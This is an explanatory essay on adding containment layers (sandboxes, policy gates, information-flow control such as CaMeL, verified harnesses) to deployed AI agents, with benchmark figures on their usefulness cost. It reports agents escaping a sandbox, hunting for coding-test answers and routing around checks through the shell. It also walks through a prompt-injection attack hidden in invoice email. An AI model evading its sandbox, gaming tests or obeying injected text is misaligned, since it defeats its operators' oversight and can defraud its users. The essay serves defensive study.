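# Can Safety Architecture Be Retrofitted to Deployed AI Agents?

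## What it means to retrofit safety to an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, which ordinary software then carries out. Agents write and run code, sort email, browse the web and organise files, often with the passwords and permissions of the person they work for. Retrofitting safety to an agent means adding a containment layer after someone has built the agent or put it to use. A containment layer is software outside the model that enforces limits on what the agent can reach or do. Engineers, security officials and AI researchers disagree about whether such retrofits can work on a large scale and whether they are worth their cost.

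The disagreement matters more as agents gain access. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but its developers now routinely work with Claude that way. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with its access. According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have made failures steadily less likely, while the blast radius has only grown.

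### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. The software company Octopus Deploy notes in its guide to securing agents that a model cannot open a file, load a web page or save a record. Florida Atlantic University's teaching page *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request from the model for an action, such as sending an email or running a command.

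In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the earlier text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool call, and a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, explains that the harness has to replay the whole conversation each time because the model carries no memory from one step to the next. He adds that a simple loop takes only a few dozen lines of code.

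For example, the owner of a small firm might set up an assistant that reads the firm's email, browses the web and pays invoices. The owner types "pay the invoices that came in this week". The harness sends that sentence to the model with the list of tools, and the model replies with a request to search the inbox. The harness runs the search and adds the five emails it finds to the model's input. The model then requests the attachments, then a supplier's web page to confirm an address, then a payment of £1,840 to a particular account. The harness passes the payment to the bank and adds the bank's confirmation to the model's input, and the model writes the owner a short message saying the bills are paid.

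Every effect on the outside world, including moving money, went through the harness and its tools, so a limit can be added there without changing the model. But the owner never named a payee or an amount, and both came from the emails, which anyone can send. A request like this, which leaves the action or its details to content the agent will find, is an under-specified task. An assistant that could not handle such tasks would save its owner little work.

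The invoice assistant is fairly narrow. Octopus Deploy contrasts shared agents, which a company builds and tests for one specialised job, with local agents, which individuals assemble on their own machines from whatever tools and credentials they have. Many local agents are open-ended agents, which have broad access and loosely stated goals, so nobody can list their actions in advance. The invoice assistant would become an open-ended agent too if its owner gave it a command line and told it to keep the office running.

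### Where harm comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside.

Misuse covers carelessness as well as malice. A bookkeeper might tell the invoice assistant to pay a friend's account, or the owner, in a hurry, might tell it to skip an important check.

Misbehaviour is harmful action that no one asked for. The assistant might pay the same bill twice because a reminder looked like a new invoice, or split the £1,840 into two payments to get around a £1,000 limit on single payments. Anthropic has seen real cases of the second kind. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models are not necessarily less risky. Anthropic's engineers observe that they make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody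 thought to write down.

Outside attackers can hack the software around the model, as they can any software, but the attack specific to agents is prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, one of the five emails might contain a line in white text on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that all outstanding sums should go to a new account. The owner can't see the line, but the harness passes it to the model with the rest of the email, and the model's next tool call may send money to the attacker.

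*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way language models work. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model can't, because it predicts each token, a fragment of a word, from all the text so far, including both the owner's request and the attacker's instructions. Training and special markings can make the model less likely to obey the attacker, but David C thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever eliminate the flaw the way programmers eliminated SQL injection. He advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged assistant that an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges, and to assume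 that a successful attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow.

The three sources call for different fixes in the model, since a model that resists hidden instructions may still obey a dishonest bookkeeper. A limit outside the model can cover all three. Anthropic gives the example of a password that never enters the agent's environment, so nobody can steal it from there, whether the attempt starts with a user, the model or an attacker.

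### Three grades of retrofit

Retrofits usually sit outside the model because the people who need them cannot change the model itself. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, notes that retraining means altering a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which is often impractical for people without access to them. The invoice firm lacks that access because it rents its model over the internet.

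The lightest retrofit puts limits around the agent with a sandbox and egress control. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can use, and egress control is a rule, enforced outside the agent, on where data may go. A heavier retrofit adds software that examines each tool call and allows or refuses it before it runs. The heaviest redesigns the agent's loop so that untrusted text cannot determine which actions follow. One way to do this is information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that depend on untrusted sources.

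For the invoice assistant, a sandbox could hide the payroll folder. Egress control would be awkward, since the assistant has to browse the web. A gate could refuse any payment to an account that is not on the firm's list of suppliers. A redesigned loop could settle the plan from the owner's words alone, before the model sees any email. The grades can also be combined. *AgentTrust* (2026) presents one such gate and describes it as a layer that can sit on top of any sandbox, because a sandbox constrains where actions run and the gate checks the actions themselves.

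Some products ask a second model whether an action seems safe, which doesn't enforce a limit even though it looks like a gate. Anthropic's version, the auto mode of its coding agent Claude Code, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Used alone, such a classifier is a form of model-side safety, which relies on the model's own training and judgement, or on classifiers, with no enforced limit on the model's actions. It also matters where a limit is placed. The chipmaker NVIDIA, a vendor of agent software, argues that a harness built for its users to modify is a poor place for a guarantee, since the agent might be able to modify the controls too.

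### The case for enforced limits

Moon and Varshney (2026) make the most demanding version of the argument in *Containment Verification*. Every safety method that works on the model depends on some property of its learned behaviour that nobody can prove. High-risk engineering does not rely on such proofs. A nuclear reactor's control rods, for example, drop by gravity when active control is lost, whatever caused the loss. Moon and Varshney propose to assume that the model might request any action, and to prove that the harness, the software surrounding the model, permits only what the policy allows. Such proofs are possible in principle because the harness is conventional software. Many of the most serious failures, including stolen data, destroyed files and irreversible payments, require the agent to cross a boundary where software can stop it.

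Supporters add that limits need not make an agent less useful. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* applies the principle of least privilege, under which each worker gets only the access the job requires. Strict rules hamper human employees because their tasks vary from day to day, but a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task and give it only the files that task needs. Limits on access also let people stop watching every step. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, permission requests to users fell by 84%.

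Several prominent figures support placing safety controls outside the model. Centrum.cz's *Nadella z Microsoftu chce, aby šla AI kdykoli vypnout* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants a separate control layer outside the model and would treat the model as if it may already be compromised, although Microsoft has announced no product or company rule that would do this. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes an open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories ask organisations to initially keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default. They also call for more research on making models behave predictably, so they evidently do not regard containment as a substitute for better models.

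### The case against

The opposing position combines two independent arguments. The first is that better models will make enforced limits unnecessary. The second is that hardly anyone will adopt the limits, whether or not they are necessary.

The first argument is that models are getting better at resisting attacks. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model on a prompt injection benchmark. If such rates keep falling, a strict containment layer will prevent less and less harm while still blocking useful work. Strict rules can also be worse than good judgement. When a supplier changes banks, for example, a rule against unknown accounts blocks the honest change as well as fraud, whereas a competent clerk would phone the supplier to check. A model that reliably did the same would make the rule redundant.

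Doubts about containment strengthen this side. A reader's reply to the Understanding AI article objects that a sandbox works only while the system inside lacks the skill to break out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a similar view among researchers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They believe better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that containment depends on detecting a loss of control, and that the ability to do so has lagged behind what the systems can do.

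None of this shows that a good model is enough by itself, and Anthropic, which reports the most favourable figures, says it is not. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the attack success rate on the same benchmark rose to between 5% and 6%. A thief can send the invoice firm 100 emails at almost no cost. The doubts about sandboxes also don't show that a model would still behave well where the sandbox fails. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop is worth little if the agent can keep using its tools.

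The argument from adoption is harder to answer because it holds even if the limits work. David C cites a rule from a discussion on social media that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, notes that the proposal's author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Under this rule the invoice assistant, whose job is to pay invoices, would lose the power to pay as soon as it opened one from a stranger. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors warned in 2024, in a passage that Understanding AI quotes, that companies may have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to rivals who do. Understanding AI replies that banks, hospitals and aircraft makers already accept slow procedures because a serious mistake is worse for them than delay. That is a fair answer for those industries, but it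 gives little reason to expect the same of a five-person firm choosing an assistant. Another argument is that it is too late to impose limits because unrestricted agents are already everywhere.

### Five tests

The two positions are partly compatible, because someone can believe that enforced limits work and are badly needed, and still expect most developers to avoid them. Five questions help to separate such claims.

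1. Does the retrofit work technically? The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. For some limits a mathematical proof can take the place of a test.

2. What usefulness does it cost? Researchers measure this by clean utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes when no attack is present. The cost depends on the fit between limit and agent: *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), a study of safety layers around unmodified models, finds that a layer strict enough for one model blocks too much of another's legitimate work.

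3. Do developers and users adopt it? A design that exists only in a research paper protects nobody, and the small firm can switch on only what its supplier offers.

4. Does it stay switched on? Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests that Claude Code showed them, and paid less attention the more they saw. Even the author of the Understanding AI article, who thinks agents fairly easy to control, began giving Claude Code blanket permission for many common commands because the requests were a nuisance.

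5. Does it cover the harms that matter? Codex's sandbox applies only to the command tool that comes with it, as Bolin notes, and tools that users add from elsewhere have to enforce limits of their own. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness from their guarantee, along with any effect that bypasses the interface they verify. A supplier list would stop the invoice assistant from paying a stranger, but it would not stop the assistant from paying a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived.

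## What enforcement outside the model can and cannot guarantee

The white text in the supplier's email, which redirects payments to a new account, is a useful test of each grade of retrofit. Suppose it works and the model requests a payment of £1,840 to the attacker's account. Whether the payment goes through depends on the software between that request and the bank.

### A sandbox with egress control

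A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection. In a sandbox, the operating system or a virtual machine hides some files and blocks some requests, and the program should not be able to lift these restrictions from inside. Egress control usually relies on a proxy, a separate program that receives all outgoing network traffic and forwards only traffic to approved addresses.

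The invoice firm could hide its payroll folder from the assistant and allow connections only to the mail server and the bank. An instruction in the white text to upload the payroll to a stranger's website would then fail even if the model followed it, because the assistant could reach neither the folder nor the website. The line about the new bank account would still succeed, because the payment would go to the bank, an approved address, through the tool the owner installed for payments, and neither control checks the account number.

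In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a short paper from the security company SentinelAI, Tallam and Miller (2025) give the same warning about email. If a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still send confidential data in a message that looks ordinary. Data has already leaked from a released agent product through an approved domain. This grade of retrofit therefore stops harmful actions outside the agent's job but does little to prevent misuse of the actions its job involves.

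### A gate that checks each action

A policy gate examines the content of a tool call as well as its destination. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the gate as a sidecar, a separate process that runs beside the agent and handles every tool call, message and file access. The sidecar gets its rules from a control plane that the agent cannot reach. It can allow a request, deny it, remove some of its data or send it to a person for approval. The sidecar needs nothing from inside the agent, so a firm can add one to an agent whose model and code it cannot change.

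For the invoice assistant, the supplier-list rule stops the £1,840 payment, no matter how persuasive the white text was. The gate can refer unknown accounts to the owner instead of refusing them, so honest suppliers who change banks still get paid.

An attacker who learns about the gate will change the white text. If the assistant also maintains the supplier list, the attacker can tell it to update the supplier's details first and pay afterwards. The firm permits both actions. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that ordinary policy engines miss such attacks because they judge one request at a time and keep no record of earlier ones. Splitting a payment to stay under a £1,000 limit works for the same reason. Tallam, who writes from an AI company, proposes a gate that takes the whole session into account. An agent that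 has read a confidential file could lose the right to send messages outside the firm until the session ends. The checks are fast, taking less than ten microseconds per decision in a partial implementation, but people have to do the harder work of identifying dangerous combinations of actions beforehand.

Some decisions also depend on context that a list of accounts or addresses doesn't capture. Medical details may belong in a message to a health app but not in one to a restaurant-booking service, even if the firm has approved both. For such cases, Tran and colleagues follow the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum in describing a flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type and terms of transmission. Where a firm can state the acceptable flows in those terms, a sidecar can check them as fixed rules. For the remaining cases, Tran and colleagues add a component that interprets the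 situation. This brings back part of the weakness that the gate should remove, because, as they concede, an attacker might win approval by manipulating the context the component receives.

### Information-flow control and CaMeL

Information-flow control checks where the account number came from. The idea is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes a system called ADEPT that automatically gave each new file the highest secrecy classification of any data used to create it. Designs for agents label data by trust as well as by secrecy.

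A leading example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, and Tallam and Miller both describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program that calls the tools. It never reads untrusted text directly.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
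3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model reads the text. This quarantined model has no tools and can only return values in a fixed format, such as an amount or an account number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the parties who may receive it. A value computed from labelled values inherits their labels.
5. Before a tool runs, a policy written for that tool checks the labels on its inputs.

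For "pay the invoices that came in this week", the planning model might write:

```
for email in search_inbox("invoices from this week"):
    bill = extract(email, ["supplier", "account", "amount"])
    pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The planning model writes this program before either model reads an email, so nothing in an email can add a step to it. White text telling the assistant to forward the payroll has no effect, because the program has no line that forwards anything and the quarantined model has no tool for forwarding. To stop the same attack, a gate would need a rule against forwarding the payroll.

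The false account number is harder to stop because the program needs an account number, and the quarantined model may well return the attacker's. A label records who supplied a value but doesn't show whether the value is correct. A policy against paying accounts labeled as coming from emails would block this payment, but it would also block payment of the four honest invoices, because their account numbers came from emails too.

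The firm has two ways to repair this. The program could look up each account in the firm's own supplier records and take only the supplier's name and the amount from the email, or the owner could confirm each new account. Garby and colleagues call such a decision to trust a value "endorsement". In their own system, a program can endorse a value only through an explicit command, so a reviewer can find every place where it happens. With either repair, a person supplies details that the original request left out. Repairs of this kind don't help with a request like "deal with whatever today's emails ask for", because the planning model cannot write the steps of a task that only the emails describe. Enforcement can also make a system much less useful, even on ordinary tasks. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility in one banking benchmark.

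The tracking itself can also contain gaps. Garby and colleagues show one with a program that should not reveal whether a customer's balance exceeds a threshold. The program uses two variables, `rich` and `tmp`, which both start as true:

- If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false, and CaMeL labels `tmp` as secret.
- If `tmp` is still true, the program sets `rich` to false.

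For a wealthy customer, `tmp` is false and the program skips the second assignment. CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it, so `rich` stays true and unlabelled. The program can then email the value of `rich` to anyone. An ordinary loop outside the interpreter that retries failed runs creates another gap. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of secret data, and a program that triggers enough retries can extract the whole secret.

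Both leaks require a program written to leak. The planning model does not read emails, so an outside attacker would have to influence it another way, for instance through the user's request. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL assumes this request is honest. The leaks are a more direct problem if the planning model itself misbehaves.

Garby and colleagues close such gaps with LLMbda, a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on. They prove a property called noninterference, which roughly means that changing an input does not affect any output that should not depend on it. Because a language model's replies vary at random, the theorem is about the probabilities of outputs. It does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. They checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorem covers every program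 in the language, including agents that write and run code. But to benefit from it, a firm would have to rebuild its agent in LLMbda, which barely counts as a retrofit.

### Proving what a harness permits

Moon and Varshney prove a result about the harness, and their only assumption about the model is that its requests belong to a fixed list of action types. The harness starts each step in a state *s*, receives an action *a*, produces an event *e* and moves to a new state *s′*. The event is an effect on the outside world, or no effect if the harness rejects the action. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is a condition that each step either meets or breaks. The invoice firm's policy might be that if *e* is a payment, the account is on the supplier list in *s*.

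The proof compares two descriptions of the harness. One is a short specification of what a safe harness does, and the other models the operation of the real one in detail. Moon and Varshney establish two facts about them:

- The specification meets the policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
- Every step of the detailed model corresponds to a step of the specification with the same action and a matching event, and if the specification's step meets the policy, so does the detailed one.

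The detailed harness and the specification start in matching states. Whatever the model requests, the harness takes a step that has a safe counterpart in the specification, and the states still match afterwards. By induction, every step of every run meets the policy.

The proof covers every possible sequence of actions, so it doesn't depend on how the model chooses them or how capable or hostile the model is. Unlike a measured attack success rate, the guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as models improve or attackers practise.

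Moon and Varshney carried out the proof for PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The policy allowed the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take only a fixed number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. But PocketFlow's interface has only four types of action, and Moon and Varshney leave frameworks with dozens to future work.

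The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the real system. One is that every effect the agent can have passes through the verified interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The theorem does not apply if the agent can open a network connection some other way or exploit a bug in the operating system, so they recommend running a sandbox underneath.

The other assumption is that the policy expresses what its owner wants. Their own tests show how easily this can fail. They used language models to write the specifications, and in one version for a document-retrieval agent, the log of tool calls always stayed empty. The rule that every logged call must be on the approved list was true only because there was nothing to check. The specification still passed all three automatic quality checks and the final proof.

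Proving the harness correct adds little if the agent is permitted to run any shell command, because that one permission lets it delete files or send data away. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found at least partial shell access in all five of the widely used agents it examined. The proof would add more if narrower tools replaced the shell, but much of a coding agent's usefulness comes from shell access.

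### Harm through permitted channels

All three grades have trouble with a harmful act that uses a permitted channel. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) studied an early form of this problem, in which a customer gives private data to a program someone else owns and wants to be sure the program will not pass the data to its owner. Lampson described three ways the data could leak. The program could write it somewhere the owner can read, send it through a legitimate channel such as the bill, or use a covert channel, which is something nobody intended for communication. For example, the program could vary how hard it works the computer so that another program can detect the pattern.

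Total isolation would prevent every leak, but Lampson called it "quite impractical", because a program that cannot call any other program can do very little. An isolated invoice assistant could not read email or pay anyone.

Lampson's treatment of the bill applies well to agents. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program can encode private data in the amount charged. A standard form for bills reduces the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits. Removing it completely requires the customer to determine what the bill will contain and the system to enforce this, an arrangement Lampson compared to a purchase order. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply concluded that closing storage and legitimate channels reduces efficiency only a little, whereas closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

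An agent's legitimate channels can carry much more than a bill can. An email can hold an entire customer list, and a payment can do damage just by arriving. Lampson's remedy still works where the firm issues purchase orders, because a gate can match each invoice to an order and refuse any that differ. But this requires the firm to specify the task by fixing the payee and the amount in advance, so the remedy is not available for under-specified tasks.

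For the covert channels, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative: accept some leakage and limit its rate. The same approach suits permitted actions. If the bank caps the assistant's spending at £2,000 a week, a thief can still steal, but the firm knows it can lose no more than that through the account.

### Tasks without a specification

A gate can enforce only rules that someone has written down. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) distinguishes structural integrity from semantic safety. Ordinary software can check with certainty whether an invoice has all its required fields or whether an agent followed the approved procedure, but not whether a payment makes sense or a message is harmful. ElBendary leaves those questions to models and classifiers that can raise an alarm but cannot make the decision.

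ElBendary, who writes from a software company, also believes that security must be part of a system's design and that adding it afterwards is a mistake, but his own method gives a reason to doubt this. It starts from a description of what must be true before and after each operation in a business process, and what to do when something goes wrong. A firm can write that description as easily for an invoice assistant it already uses as for one it is planning. He argues for his view but doesn't formally prove it, and it applies mainly to systems whose structure leaves no place to check these conditions.

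Nobody can write such a description for an agent whose job is to "keep the office running". Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to refuse access unless a rule grants it. They reasoned that showing no unauthorised use is possible means anticipating every threat, and a rule that permits only named actions avoids much of that work. For an open-ended agent, the list of named actions will be either too short for the job or so long that it permits most kinds of harm. Asking the owner about everything else adds little protection if owners behave like the users Anthropic observed, who approved nearly every request.

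Dividing the work into smaller tasks helps to some extent. Tran and colleagues suggest that an agent should begin each task with no permission to send data anywhere, then receive narrow permissions that name a destination, a type of data and a purpose. An agent that books a meeting would get access to one calendar and one colleague's address. But a person or a model still has to decide what each task needs. Having a person decide uses up much of the time the agent saves, while a model's mistakes become mistakes in the policy. Tran and colleagues regard the right level of detail for such permissions as an open question. They also note that fixed rules work best when a firm knows its agents and their procedures in advance, whereas many agents start sub-agents and pick up new tools as they work.

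### Checking every path

Even a perfect rule fails if the agent can act without being checked against it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, as Tallam summarises it, requires a check on every access to every object. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, against this principle and found that access checks applied only to individual tools. When the file tool blocked a write to a forbidden location, the agent could still write there through the shell.

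Other gaps were less obvious. All three agents save a record of each session, and when resuming a session, all three accepted a forged entry in that record as a message from the user. Someone able to edit the file could therefore give the agent instructions without prompt injection. Sub-agents inherited the permissions of the agent that started them. Li and colleagues tested one model and particular versions of each product, running unattended, and measured whether boundaries held, not how often real attacks succeed. Their experiments do show that a check can work correctly and still leave another route unprotected.

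The invoice assistant might have the same problem. If the firm adds a supplier-list check to the payment tool but the assistant's browser is also logged in to the bank, the assistant can pay the attacker through the bank's website, and the check never runs. The firm could remove the login from the browser, so that the payment tool is the only route. It could also ask the bank to enforce the same limit on the account, which would cover every route. In general, a retrofit can cover every route more easily when it sits next to what it protects.

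Li and colleagues judge defences by three criteria from the early computer security literature. A check should be impossible to bypass, safe from alteration by the program it controls, and simple enough for people to verify. Rules written in the model's prompt fail all three. Hooks, which intercept tool calls, and information-flow control meet the first two and partly meet the third. Li and colleagues judge that sandboxes meet all three. Moon and Varshney rate sandboxes more cautiously, because engineers test and audit the underlying operating system but do not usually prove it correct. Their example supports the more cautious rating. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that allowed a program to gain extra privileges, went undetected for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026.

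Saltzer and Schroeder explained that such flaws last so long because normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access, so unwanted openings go unnoticed until someone looks for them. They recommended keeping protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line. They also warned that concentrating on mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the system as a whole. This warning applies to a firm that verifies its harness but not its browser.

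### Whether better models would be enough

Containment is imperfect, but better models may not make it unnecessary, because their owners may trust them with more access, which increases the damage a failure can do. The expected loss per task is the chance of a harmful failure multiplied by the damage it causes. Suppose an agent fails harmfully in 1 task in 1,000 and each failure costs $10,000. The expected loss is $10 per task. If a better model fails in only 1 task in 10,000, but has enough access that each failure costs $500,000, the expected loss rises to $50 per task even though the agent is ten times more reliable.

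The figures are invented, but both move in the direction that Anthropic reports. Expected loss falls only if reliability improves by a larger factor than the damage grows. Different assumptions give different results:

| Case | Chance of failure per task | Damage per failure | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, limited access | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 |
| Better model, wide access | 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $50 |
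| Much better model, wide access | 1 in 50,000 | $500,000 | $10 |
| Better model, damage capped at $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 |
| Better model, damage capped at $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 |

Better models alone would reverse the result if failures became rarer than 1 in 50,000. The result would also change if most failures were mild, because the calculation treats every failure as the worst one possible. If the average failure of the better model cost $50,000, the expected loss would be $5, half the original figure. Attackers could raise the expected loss, because they choose their targets and can try repeatedly. An agent with access to $500,000 is likely to face more attempts than one with access to $10,000, and its failure rate may be higher than the rate measured in tests.

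A higher expected loss can also be worth accepting. If wide access earns the owner an extra $100 per task, an extra $40 of expected loss is a good bargain for a large company that runs many thousands of tasks and can absorb an occasional large loss, but it may be a bad one for a five-person firm that a single $500,000 loss would bankrupt.

The calculation should also include failures of the containment layer. Suppose a layer limits the damage to $10,000 but breaks down in 1 failure out of 100, letting the full $500,000 through. The average damage per failure is then $14,900, and the expected loss is $1.49 per task. This assumes the layer is no more likely to break when the model misbehaves, which may be false if the model can find flaws in its sandbox. If the layer broke down in half of all failures, the expected loss would be $25.50, less than $50 but well above the $10 of the earlier model.

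By the same calculation, the more reliable layer saves the firm about $48.50 per task, so it is worth having as long as the useful work it blocks is worth less than that.

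## Experiments on what containment costs in usefulness

A containment layer that saves $48.50 per task, as in the invented example above, can still lose money overall if it stops the agent from finishing its work. If the layer makes the agent fail 3.5 more tasks in every 100, it pays for itself only if a finished task is worth less than about $1,400. If the agent fails 40 more, that threshold drops to about $120. Researchers have measured losses of both sizes, in one case for the same design with the same model.

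### How the tests work

Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, the year before they published CaMeL. Each workplace, called a suite, has its own tools and data. The banking suite, for example, has bills, past transactions and a tool for sending money. The agent tries to carry out a user's request by calling these tools, which changes the simulated data, and software then checks the outcome.

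Researchers first run every task without an attack to measure clean utility. To measure the attack success rate, they then hide instructions in the content the agent will read. Each attack case pairs one user task with one attacker's goal, so 16 banking tasks and nine goals make 144 cases. Many papers also report utility under attack, the share of attack cases in which the agent still completes the user's task.

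The task sets are small. In a version with 57 tasks, an agent that completes 38 has a clean utility of 66.7%, and each additional failure lowers that figure by 1.75 percentage points. A difference of two or three points between defences therefore represents only one or two tasks.

### Why estimates of CaMeL's cost differ

Debenedetti and colleagues found that CaMeL, which fixes its plan before any model reads untrusted text, modestly reduced usefulness. They reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended system, or about 92% as many.

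Later reruns look much worse for CaMeL. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured a clean utility of about 30% for CaMeL, against about 64% without a defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 26.3% against 66.7% with the same model. *AGENTSYS* used 97 tasks, while *AutoDojo* left out AgentDojo's office suite and used 57, so the low score doesn't depend on one choice of tasks.

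The choice of model explains part of the gap. CaMeL needs a model that can write a complete program before it has seen any data, which is harder than choosing one step at a time. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the agent kept 39% of its usefulness. Ma and colleagues found that with the newer GPT-5.4-mini it kept 68%, completing 52.6% of tasks under CaMeL and 77.2% undefended. But a model that does well in an ordinary agent loop may still do badly under CaMeL. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the highest undefended score of the five models they tested, 89.5%, and fell to 38.6% under CaMeL.

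Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on a banking benchmark, so scores with the checks on and off describe very different products. Ma and colleagues used the original code and policies.

The quality of the implementation can matter even more. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. On a set of 60 tasks, a plain version completed four at the first attempt. They then gave the planning model detailed instructions for checking the state of the screen and recovering from errors, along with a new function for these checks, and the score rose to 25. The separation between planning and untrusted content stayed the same. A poor score for CaMeL may therefore partly reflect how little work went into adapting it. A firm planning a retrofit, or its supplier, would have to do that work, and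 Foerster and colleagues compare their own effort to that of building an agent framework.

### Isolation without a fixed plan

Wen and colleagues blame CaMeL's losses on its rigid plans, and their design, AgentSys, lets the agent choose each step as it goes. The main agent never reads a raw email or web page. Before each tool call, it lists the fields it expects back, such as a supplier's name and an amount. A temporary worker agent then reads the result and returns only those fields. Before a worker takes an action with outside effects, another model compares the action with the user's request. If that model rejects the action, the system strips text that looks like instructions and lets the worker try again.

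With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent, and only 0.78% of attacks succeeded. Wen and colleagues attribute the gain to a shorter working memory, since the main agent no longer carries pages of irrelevant text from one step to the next. With isolation alone, without the two extra checks, AgentSys completed 56.1% of ordinary tasks, and 2.19% of attacks succeeded.

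The protection is weaker than CaMeL's, however. The check doesn't cover the main agent's tool calls, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a returned field can still contain an attacker's text. If the invoice assistant asked for an account number, the false one from the white text would fit the field. The check also relies on a model's judgement, so AgentSys is partly a form of model-side safety.

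### Ten defences on five models

AutoDojo adds an attacker that adapts to AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The attacker can't see the model or the defence and learns only how often its earlier attempts succeeded. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences this way. Two add warnings to the model's input, four filter the text the agent reads, and the remaining four restrict what the agent can do:

- Progent is a gate. A model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, which it can update during the task, and ordinary software enforces the list.
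- DRIFT has a model plan the sequence of tool calls in advance and then judge whether each new action fits the plan.
- ROPE traces the origin of each sensitive detail in a tool call, such as an account number, and blocks the call if the detail came from untrusted content.
- CaMeL uses the design described above.

The table gives clean utility, in per cent, for three of these and for PIGuard, one of the filters.

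| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 63.2 | 49.1 | 26.3 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2 | 57.9 | 66.7 | 28.1 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 | 78.9 | 59.6 | 38.6 | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 45.6 | 40.4 | 47.4 |

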